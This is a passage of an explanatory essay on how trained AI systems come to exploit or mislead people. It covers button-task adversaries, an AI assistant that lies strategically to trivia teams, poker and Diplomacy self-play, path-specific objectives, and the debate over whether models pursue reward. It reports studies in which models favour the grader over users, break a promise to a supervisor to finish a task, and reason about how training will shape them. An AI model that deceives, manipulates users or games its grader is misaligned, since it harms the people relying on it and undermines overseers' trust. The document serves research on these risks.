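The button task also gives a way to compare trained adversaries with human designers. In Dan and Loewenstein's competition, researchers submitted schedules for the same 100 presses and 50 payouts, with the same aim of drawing people to a target. A static schedule fixed every payout in advance, and the rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules. A dynamic schedule could respond to each person's presses. Some entrants used quantitative models of choice to search for a good schedule, while others relied on psychological principles, such as the strong influence of first impressions.

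In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded that the quantitative approach was the most successful. The winning schedule used a model called CATIE and beat the schedules based on Q-learning and intuition. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), CATIE combines several tendencies, including inertia, trend-following and exploration.

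This conclusion appears to concern the static schedules, because the highest score in the competition went to a dynamic schedule that two researchers had designed from a psychological hunch. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time. The margins they give imply that the best static schedule scored about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, the designers' own account, reports that their best static entry scored roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winning static schedule. The best results in the competition were as follows.

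| Type of schedule | Best quantitative design | Best psychological design |
|---|---|---|
| Static | about 65% | about 64% |
| Dynamic | below 69.8% | 69.8% |

The designers got the idea from watching colleagues try early versions. The colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, which suggested that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with a button to keep it going. The designers called their schedule RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". It rewarded every second press of the target button at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, before the intervals shortened again. If the person tried the other button, the pattern stopped and resumed only after they had returned to the target for a while. RaCaS placed the other button's rewards on turns when the person seemed committed to the target, and left the rest until the end of the session.

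RaCaS scored 69.8% and the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues scored 70% in the same task, with people recruited from the same website and paid at the same rates. Nobody has tested the two side by side, so the match could be partly luck. Both work mainly by hiding the other button's payouts from people who have stopped looking. The adversary learned this through reward training, without a psychologist's help, though it needed data from 484 people. The designers of RaCaS found the same method without reward training, so a score of about 70% does not show that reward maximisation gives a program special power over people.

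The competition also gives a better idea of how much the steering reduced people's earnings. People who faced RaCaS collected about 25 payouts. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that, among people who faced the rival schedules, those who had divided their presses fairly evenly collected 30.6 on average and the rest 28.6. Within the RaCaS group, too, the people who had favoured one button most strongly earned the least. The people RaCaS steered did no worse than if they had pressed at random, but they were trying to collect as much as they could, and they probably missed three or more payouts by staying with the pattern. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report what their participants earned, but their adversary hid payouts in a similar way, so it may have had a similar effect on earnings.

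It remains unclear which weakness RaCaS exploits. People may like being able to predict payouts, feel that they control them, or dislike uncertainty, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations. But they argue that a model of people as learners who respond only to payouts is incomplete.

### Who can be steered

An average of 70% can hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes some people easier to steer than others. They analysed data from a two-button task and a go/no-go task in which a reinforcement learning adversary had manipulated people. The data are probably those that Dezfouli and colleagues had made public, because both tasks match theirs, as does the kind of network that George and colleagues set out to replace.

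George and colleagues fitted a neural network with only four units to people's choices and then examined its fixed points. A fixed point is the preference the network settles on when it repeatedly receives the same input, such as "pressed this button, no payout". They express this preference in logits, where 0 means indifference. For an unrewarded press of one of the buttons, the fixed point was −0.24 under normal conditions and 1.11 under the adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of pressing the same button again, the probability rose from about 44% to 75%.

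In a second account of the work, George and colleagues report that the network's response to rewarded presses did not change significantly. The adversary seems to have made people more tolerant of unrewarded presses without much changing their reaction to rewarded ones. That would explain how it could reward the target button less often without people switching to the other button.

The fixed point under normal conditions also predicted how susceptible a person was, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted the adversary were those who had been nearly indifferent to begin with. This makes sense if the adversary works by changing how people respond to a missing payout, since it would then have less influence over someone whose preference hardly moves. George and colleagues propose using the measure to identify susceptible users before any manipulation begins, and to monitor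 services for signs of manipulation.

There are two reasons to wait for more evidence before doing so. First, the slope of the relationship is −0.86 logits per logit, which suggests that "susceptibility" here means the change from a person's starting value. In that case, two people who start one logit apart end up only 0.14 logits apart. Noisy measurement alone can produce this pattern, because people whose starting value is measured too low by chance will tend to show a larger rise afterwards. Second, if the data do come from Dezfouli and colleagues, who tested different people with and without the adversary, no person's behaviour can be compared directly across the two conditions.

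The fixed points can also make an effect look larger than it was. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go trials moved from −2.81 to 1.32. If these values are read as log-odds of pressing the space bar, the probability of pressing it rose from 6% to 79%, but the people Dezfouli and colleagues tested made only about two extra mistakes each. A fixed point describes where the network would settle after an endless run of identical trials, which no participant experienced.

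### An assistant that misleads its team

In the button task, people didn't know that anyone was trying to influence them. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied a more familiar situation, in which people get advice from an AI assistant and decide how far to trust it. They put 75 university students into teams of three, and each team answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an assistant's help.

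In each round, the team chose the question's difficulty and its members answered individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those with the right answer, so a team did better if it knew whom to trust. Everyone then learned the correct answer.

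The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first 10 rounds, then worked against the team for the remaining 15. In each of those 15 rounds, a planning program chose whether the assistant would give the right answer or a wrong one. The program used a model of the team's trust to estimate how each option would affect that round and later ones, and picked the option with the higher total reward. When the assistant lied, it backed the wrong answer of whichever member had the best record so far.

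Lying in every round would waste the assistant's influence, because people would soon stop giving it points. One of the two trust models that Musaffar and colleagues used makes this trade-off explicit. It treats trust in a teammate as a random quantity with an average of

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f)

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and w_s and w_f set how strongly each kind affects trust. Suppose both weights are 1 and the assistant has been right in 8 of the first 10 rounds. Average trust is then 9/12, or 0.75. One lie lowers it to 9/13, about 0.69, and five in a row lower it to 9/17, about 0.53. A team member who has been right 4 times in 10 stands at 5/12, about 0.42. In this model a good early record pays for several lies.

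The other model, a neural network trained on the behaviour of earlier teams, predicted people's allocations better, although the published version of the paper (Musaffar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the psychological model was not far behind. The attacks' effects differed more clearly. The assistant that planned with the neural network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams. The assistant that used the psychological model also lowered the scores of its 12 teams, but by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The two assistants also had different rewards, and one planned five rounds ahead while the other planned the whole game, so the quality of the trust model may not explain all of the difference.

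Musaffar and colleagues measured the damage against a projection, which assumed that without the attack each team would have kept scoring as it had in the first 10 rounds. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant for comparison. Harder questions don't seem to explain the fall in scores. In the rounds for which the paper gives a breakdown, the mix of difficulty levels was about the same before and during the attack, and average accuracy was 42% before and 45% during it. If teams normally improve as they learn who is good at trivia, the projection is too low and the attack did more harm than it appears, whereas tiredness would make the projection too high.

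It is unclear how much of the harm came from the planning. An assistant that simply became less accurate after round 10 would also have lowered the scores, and the experiment had no such assistant for comparison. The teams noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer and fewer points to the neural-network assistant's answers as the rounds went by, but by then they had already lost a good deal.

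It is also unclear whether the assistant exploited a bias. It had been right 75% of the time in a game where the average accuracy was about 42%, so a perfectly rational team would have given it a lot of weight in round 11. Much of the loss probably came from what the team couldn't know. People would show a bias if they kept trusting the assistant for longer than its record justified, but Musaffar and colleagues did not compare their teams with a perfectly rational one.

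They did give the same records to several language models, along with the teams' conversations, and asked them to divide the points. The replay was fair because the assistant's choices had depended on who was right in earlier rounds, not on who received the points. Every model scored significantly lower during the attack, even though the instructions warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, allocated points slightly better than the people did over the whole game, but its score was among those that fell most when the attack began. This suggests that the assistant's advantage came largely from its good early record and its knowledge of the answers, which would mislead almost anyone who had to rely on them.

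## The case that it depends on how training is set up

A policy's expected reward is undefined until someone specifies which people the system interacts with, how long the interaction lasts, and which consequences of the system's actions count. Dezfouli and colleagues changed how their trustee treated people by rewarding fairness instead of earnings. Developers can also keep the reward the same and change one of these choices, and the resulting systems may treat people very differently.

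### Training against copies

The clearest examples come from self-play in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing a copy of itself. If it starts to favour rock, the copy can win more often with paper, so training shifts towards paper. Scissors then becomes the better move, followed by rock again. The policy may keep cycling, but with a suitable algorithm its average over all rounds approaches a third for each move.

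Competitive poker programs of the 2010s used an algorithm of this kind, counterfactual regret minimisation:

1. The program plays a hand against itself, at first choosing at random.
2. It goes back over one side's decisions and works out how much more or less each other action would have earned against the copy's current policy. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret.
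3. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.
4. After a very large number of hands, it takes the average of all the policies it has used.

To see why this average approaches an equilibrium, suppose side A has won u per hand on average, so side B has won −u, and neither side could have raised its average by more than a small amount ε by using a single policy throughout. B could have won at most −u + ε per hand against A's average policy, so that policy earns at least u − ε against any opponent. A could have won at most u + ε against B's average policy, so no policy guarantees A more than u + ε. A's average policy is therefore within 2ε of the best possible guarantee, and ε shrinks as training goes on.

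This calculation doesn't use any person's habits, but the resulting policy can still win a lot from people who make mistakes. In the simplified poker hand with one unit in the pot, B's equilibrium policy is to call half of A's bets. Against this policy, A earns 1.5 units on average by betting a winning card and only 1 by not betting it. A timid A who never bets therefore earns 0.50 per hand instead of 0.75, and B keeps the difference without adjusting to A. This isn't exploitation, because calling half the time is also B's best protection against an A who makes no mistakes.

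In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four specialists in two-player Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit its opponents, because doing so would have left it open to exploitation.

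Libratus did make some use of its opponents' play. Each night of the match, it picked out bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that it had not yet analysed, and calculated equilibrium replies to them. The professionals were looking for gaps in its policy, so their bets were a good guide to where the gaps were. Most of these new replies would work against any opponent. For some bet sizes, though, Libratus calculated its reply as if the opponent would never choose another size. Brown and Sandholm call this approach riskier and "even exploitative". Libratus used those replies only against opponents who chose that size most of the time.

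Their next program, Pluribus, made no such adjustments. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it "plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt" to its opponents' tendencies. It learned without human data, in eight days on a single server, for about $144. In 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand without learning their weaknesses, though someone watching might have thought it had.

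Equilibrium play leaves some reward uncollected. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) defines the goal as earning the most total reward against the opponents a program actually meets, and criticises equilibrium play for ignoring what the program could learn by watching them. By that definition, Libratus was not maximising reward, because its training aimed at the best result it could guarantee against any opponent. That is also a reasonable meaning of "maximise".

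### How much to risk on a habit

A program can also compromise between these two goals. Against the person who plays rock 40% of the time and each other move 30%, it could play paper with probability q and otherwise follow the equilibrium policy. The program would then earn an average of 0.1q a round, but would lose an average of q a round if the person switched to always playing scissors.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the system expects. If c is the chance that the person keeps favouring rock, and otherwise they will always play scissors, the expected reward is

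0.1qc − q(1 − c) = q(1.1c − 1)

This rises with q if c is above 10/11, or about 91%, and falls with q if c is lower. A system that maximises expected reward will therefore either always play paper or keep to the equilibrium policy, depending on its confidence. It will choose something in between only if the designer limits how much it may lose in the worst case.

Simple mixing isn't the best way to use such a limit. The third policy below moves 20 percentage points from scissors to paper and leaves rock unchanged.

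| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Average reward against the rock player | Average reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 27%, 47%, 27% (mixing with q = 0.2) | 0.02 | −0.2 |
| 33%, 53%, 13% | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.1 | −1 |

It earns twice as much as the mixture for the same risk because it keeps the full share of rock, and rock beats an opponent who switches to scissors.

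Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to calculate poker policies that exploit a model of an opponent while limiting the worst-case loss. They assume that the opponent follows a model based on past play in a share p of hands and plays as damagingly as possible in the rest, then solve for an equilibrium of this altered game. Setting p to 0 gives the ordinary equilibrium policy, and 1 gives the best response to the model. They proved that, for any p above 0, no other policy with the same worst-case loss earns more against the model.

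They tried this on A60, a poker program left over from a failed experiment. The figures are winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Policy | Against A60 | Against A80, another weak program | Against the equilibrium program | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −620 | −142 |
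| Robust response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 0 | 56 |

The approximate equilibrium policy won only about 4% of what the best response won from A60. But the best response lost heavily to nearly everyone else, while the robust response gave up most of the gain to avoid almost all of the risk. Johanson and colleagues typically built each opponent model from five million observed hands. That many hands are easy to collect from a program, but they are far more than anyone plays against one person, which helps to explain why the poker champions did so little opponent modelling.

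Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, studied how a player in a repeated game can exploit an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least what equilibrium play would earn. The player can do this by risking only what the opponent has already given away. Each time the timid A shows a winning card that they didn't bet, B is half a unit ahead of the guarantee. B can risk that half unit on a policy fitted to A's habits, and if the guess is wrong, B's expected total still doesn't fall below the guarantee. The method gains nothing in rock-paper-scissors, because equilibrium play there doesn't profit from an opponent's mistakes, so B never has anything extra to risk.

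In full-scale poker, programs know only an approximate equilibrium, so it is harder to define safe play. Jeary and Turrini instead measure safety against the worst-case result of the program's own policy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a similar worst-case baseline and applies it to every policy the program tries, including those it tries only to learn about the opponent. In all of this work, the designer decides how much the program may risk to exploit an opponent's habits, and the reward for winning a hand stays the same.

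### More players and shared interests

The guarantee behind equilibrium play fails when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium, their points will probably not be evenly spaced, even though nobody has made a mistake.

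Pluribus won at six-player poker anyway. Self-play did much worse in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly, so players need allies. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

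Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 78% against leading human players, after a correction for luck. It had not reached an equilibrium even in this version, since another program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games.

In the seven-player game, an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1%. Each program scored below average when it was the only one of its kind, which suggests that the two had learned incompatible conventions about who supports whom. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA with the same method and reward, changing only the random starting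 point. A single copy of either DORA playing against six of the other scored between 3% and 8%, so the reward and training method together did not determine how the program would play.

The next version of the work put human play into the training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gave each simulated player a score of

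u − λD

where u is the reward from the game, D measures how far the player's policy is from a model that imitates people, and λ sets the cost of that distance. This has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF. A player with a large λ behaves much like a person, and one with a small λ mostly plays for reward. Self-play included both kinds, and the finished program, Diplodocus, used a small λ itself. For comparison, BRBot learned an approximate best response to six players who simply imitated people.

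Four programs played in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | Trained with | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 32 |
| BRBot | Imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies kept close to human play to varying degrees | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | The same, with a higher minimum λ | 27% | 1 |

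All four programs aimed for a high score in the same game, so the choice of training partners probably accounts for most of DORA's poor result. The gap between BRBot and Diplodocus is within the margin of error, but Diplodocus did clearly better in games among programs, scoring 28–29% to BRBot's 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people make fewer terrible moves than the model that imitates them, so a program trained as a best response to that model learns to rely on blunders that people don't make. Dezfouli and colleagues had a similar worry about their learner models.

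Even when the program started from human play, it drifted away from it during ordinary self-play. The penalty prevented this.

These results don't show how much of Diplodocus's advantage came from exploiting people. Some of it probably came from being a better ally. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with. A program can use what it learns from human play to cooperate with people as well as to beat them.

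### How far ahead the reward reaches

The period over which training adds up reward matters as much as the opponent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a small example in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

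If training counts only the reward from the next action, the agent takes the long way, since that earns 1 and pushing earns 0. If training counts two actions, pushing the person and then taking the short way earns 10. Developers often compromise by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Pushing is then worth 10γ, so the agent pushes whenever γ is above 0.1.

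The same goes for the news recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. If its reward had counted only the next click, training would not have favoured showing right-wing articles to left-wing users, because doing so increased clicks only later.

A short horizon therefore removes plans that require a sacrifice now for a later gain, but not exploitation that earns reward immediately. Playing paper against the rock player earns reward in the same round, and so does selling someone a way out of a bet. A trustee that counted only the current round would never repay people to build trust it could later betray, but it would still keep whatever they sent.

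The time horizon that developers specify may also differ from the one training uses. In Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, each program learned from its current clicks. A second procedure, population-based training, periodically replaced the worst programs with copies of the best. A program that had made its users more predictable a few steps earlier scored better and was more likely to be kept. Selection therefore rewarded a delayed effect that the step-by-step learning ignored.

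### Which effects count

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to stop counting reward that the system gains by changing the person. They start from a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows connect a system's action to the things it affects and to its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from the action through that thing to the reward.

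In the ice-cream example, the agent's choice of route affects the reward directly. It also affects the reward through the person's position, because the short route yields a reward only if the person is in the river. Removing the arrow from the choice to the person's position leaves only the direct effect.

The real world still contains that arrow, so training has to ignore it deliberately. Let z(a) be the person's condition after action a, and z(d) their condition after some harmless default action d. Ordinary training favours the action that maximises R(a, z(a)). A path-specific objective favours the one that maximises

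R(a, z(d))

which is the reward the action would earn if the person had turned out as they would have under the default. In the example, this means calculating every reward as if the person stays where they are. Pushing them and then taking the short way now scores 0, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent starts its calculation from there and takes the short way. It can respond to a change in the person without having any incentive to cause one.

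In practice, someone has to estimate z(d). Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how people normally change, or assuming that people don't change. They tried all three in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Each slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often. Removing a system's incentive to change users makes it safe only if its ordinary behaviour has harmless side effects. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to be the ones that would radicalise them, so a recommender with no incentive to change that user would do so anyway.

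Treating users' tastes as fixed limits the reward a recommender gains by making people easier to exploit, but the recommender can still gain reward from biases they already have. If a user clicks on alarming headlines against their better judgement, showing them such headlines still earns reward. Developers could try to exclude from the reward every effect that passes through the user's mind, but a click is itself such an effect, so no reward would be left.

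### When people supply the data or the reward

People who think the objective is enough to explain the exploitation can accept nearly all of this. They assume there is a person in the system's environment, and self-play removes that person. They can reply that self-play works only when a program can learn everything it needs without people. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest counterexample, since agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up using English. A system that has to talk to people or keep them watching needs data from them, and training then favours whatever works on the people who supplied it.

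The reply applies to most of the systems that worry people. The button program was trained against a model of people, and RLHF takes its reward from raters' judgements, so in both cases the highest-scoring policy is a best response to recorded human habits, including errors. Even debate training, in which two copies of a model argue against each other, needs a judge, whose weaknesses help determine which arguments win.

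Training on human data makes it possible again for a system to exploit people, but the other training choices still determine which kinds of exploitation raise its reward. Two developers could truthfully say that they had trained their chatbots to maximise human approval, even though their setups reward different behaviour. One might train on a finished set of ratings, as in standard RLHF, so the chatbot can't raise its reward by changing its users. The other might keep training on users' reactions and count whether they come back next month, in which case making users more dependent on the chatbot can raise its reward.

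## The case that training builds habits, not a pursuit of reward

Even when a training set-up rewards exploiting people, the system it produces may not pursue reward. Alex Turner makes this case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that other alignment researchers have argued over since. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing its task to doing the task without reward. Turner thinks most trained systems won't be reward optimisers, and that any pursuit of reward will be secondary.

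Turner's main example is a system whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The system may later learn that the button causes these changes. But its training has never strengthened plans for getting the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would try to seize the button.

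In response to the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a training maze is also the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose overriding aim is to pass them on.

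### What one update changes

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the algorithms most often used in RLHF. In the simplest version, the system is in state s, draws an action a at random from its policy, and receives a reward R. Training then adjusts the policy:

θ_new = θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

- θ stands for the numbers inside the network that determine its policy.
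- π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took.
- ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ so that the logarithm of this probability rises fastest.
- b is a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards, so R − b is how much better than usual the action turned out.
- α sets the size of the step.

An action that did better than usual becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely.

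For a language model, the action is a whole answer. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives the answer's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the ones before it. If an answer opens with a compliment and then solves the user's problem, a good reward therefore makes both the compliment and the solution more likely. Training separates the two only over many answers, because features that tend to go with higher reward keep gaining.

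The program that sold people a way out of a bet shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose it offers prices of 10 and 20 dollars equally often, the buyer accepts both, and b, the usual earnings, is 15 dollars. The program keeps a score for each price and offers each price with probability proportional to e raised to its score. With α at 0.1, one sale at 20 dollars raises that price's score by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the program then offers 20 dollars 62% of the time. A sale at 10 dollars would have changed both scores in the same way, because it earns 5 dollars less than usual.

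This buyer would also have paid 27 dollars. But if the program never offers that price, the extra 7 dollars never enter any update. If it offers 27 dollars once in a million sales, the chance that the price comes up in the first 10,000 is only about 1%.

The same holds for the average update. Leaving out b, which cancels, it is

Σ π_θ(a | s) R(a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = ∇ Σ π_θ(a | s) R(a)

where the sum runs over all possible actions. The right-hand side is the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so it is correct to describe policy-gradient training as climbing towards higher reward. On the left, though, each action's reward counts only in proportion to how often the policy takes that action. Training climbs from wherever the base policy starts, using only what the system tries.

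Untried behaviour can still become more common indirectly. When the prices a program has tried do badly, the others become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Networks also generalise, so one that has learned to prefer 20 dollars to 10 might drift towards higher prices in general and arrive at 27, or at 30, which the buyer refuses. Oliver Sourbut makes an exception for generalisation in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, but otherwise agrees that training can't reinforce an action the system has never tried.

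### Exploiting people without seeking reward

The button program of Dezfouli and colleagues fits Turner's description well. It does not use reward as an input when it places payouts. If the researchers had wanted people to press the other button after training, the program would have kept steering them to the old one. It exploits people because doing so earned reward in training, not because it seeks reward, and this requires no knowledge that it is exploiting anyone.

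The reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system will exploit a given bias. Suppose two developers use the same reward model, which overrates flattery. One starts from a base policy that flatters the user in one answer out of twenty, and the other from a base policy that almost never does. In the first case, training has many flattering answers to reinforce. In the second, it may produce a chatbot that scores well by being clear and accurate, even though flattery would have scored higher.

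Habits and the pursuit of reward also lead to different behaviour in new situations. A chatbot with a habit of flattery will flatter even people who give it low ratings for doing so. A chatbot that pursued good ratings would stop flattering those people and look for another way to get good ratings from them, perhaps by exploiting a weakness that never came up in training. The second chatbot would be harder to make safe, because removing one form of exploitation would not remove its reason for exploiting people.

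### Systems that do aim at reward

Turner's argument does not apply to every system. Some programs work out the consequences of each option and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. The assistant that misled trivia teams in the experiment by Musaffar and colleagues was one of them, so it is literally true that it lied because it predicted more reward from lying. Turner has since added a note limiting his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

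He also sets aside the theorems showing that some algorithms reach the optimal policy, because they assume that the system tries everything often enough, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. That is a fair point about robots, but a simulation such as the news recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans can try everything without harm, so the theorems are a much better guide there.

The researcher Paul Christiano replied to Turner that training will tend to favour the pursuit of reward even in systems without a built-in planner. If a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward should get it more reward than just trying to do the task, and training strengthens whatever gets more reward. Lukas Finnveden applied this to human feedback, arguing that a system can almost always do slightly better by considering which answer the person will rate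 highest. For example, if a rater gives extra credit for a confident tone, a model that only tries to be correct will get slightly less reward on each answer than one that takes the rater into account.

Turner answers that this advantage matters only if the system already thinks about reward occasionally. He also argues that habits learned earlier can prevent this change. Once they earn nearly all the available reward, R − b is close to zero on most attempts, so there is little to drive further change. How much remains depends on how often the older habits fall short, and with human raters they may do so constantly. The writer Gwern Branwen sides with Christiano, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms and that networks can learn to pursue it internally.

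For many purposes this dispute makes no difference. Daniel Filan commented that in situations a system easily reaches during training, it will do things that roughly maximise reward, whatever goes on inside it. This is a good first approximation. To predict whether a chatbot will flatter the kind of user it encountered in training, one can look at which responses scored well and ignore the chatbot's motives. The approximation becomes unreliable when the users, the stakes or the means available to the system are new.

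### Do language models think about reward?

Researchers can test whether a system pursues reward by changing what it believes about its reward and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They tested whether models do what their users or developers want when the grader, the automatic process that scores the models' answers, rewards something else.

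1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world where the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared the styles they used.

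If the grader's preference switched, a model that follows the grader would change its style to match, while a model that follows its users would keep writing in the style they prefer.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three out of four. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in reinforcement learning and without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models favoured the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

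In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The figures show how often it broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

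The 9% figure matters most to Turner's argument. When the late version had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it nearly always kept its promise and left the task undone. This is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, a system that prefers reward without the task. Some of the drop may have occurred because all the documents dwell on honesty, which could make a model more honest whatever the grader rewards. But that would affect both rows, so it can't explain why the gap between them grew from 16 points to 78.

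Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers there steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation had therefore been helping the model earn reward.

These results count against Turner's forecast but fit his account of the mechanism. Language models are trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their early reasoning will mention them. When that reasoning precedes a good score, the update strengthens it, as it would any other reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed systems that start out as language models, and he has since accepted that RLHF may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

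The implications for exploitation are less clear, because the o3 versions were tested with a coding grader and nobody in the tests had a bias to exploit. If the grader were a person, a model that tracks what the grader rewards would have a reason to exploit that person's biases, including ones it had never exploited before. This is an inference from the coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues did not test it. Their method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues high scores for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

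Some models also reason about how reward will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally wrote, unprompted, that a bad action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The model then took this into account when deciding what to do. OpenAI has published similar examples from training an internal model, including some in which the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

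A commenter on Turner's essay had described a very similar case. In the story, which Turner approved of, training for human approval first makes a system honest. The system later realises that tricking people would also earn approval, but it avoids trying this so that training won't make it deceptive. Such a system would give up reward it could get by exploiting people because it understood how reward works.

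GLM-5.3 also seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman point out that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They noticed it while reading transcripts of other tests, so their finding shows that models can reason like this but is weak evidence of how often they do.

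### Exploitation without reward training

If reward only strengthens what a system already does, some systems should be able to exploit people before any reward training aimed at that. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their written instructions. The neutral version had to give unbiased help. The manipulative version had a hidden aim of moving the person towards one particular harmful option. Its instructions offered 100 points for success, 50 for moving the person to another harmful option, and none if the person chose the best one. The third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The points appeared only in the prompt and were not used for training.

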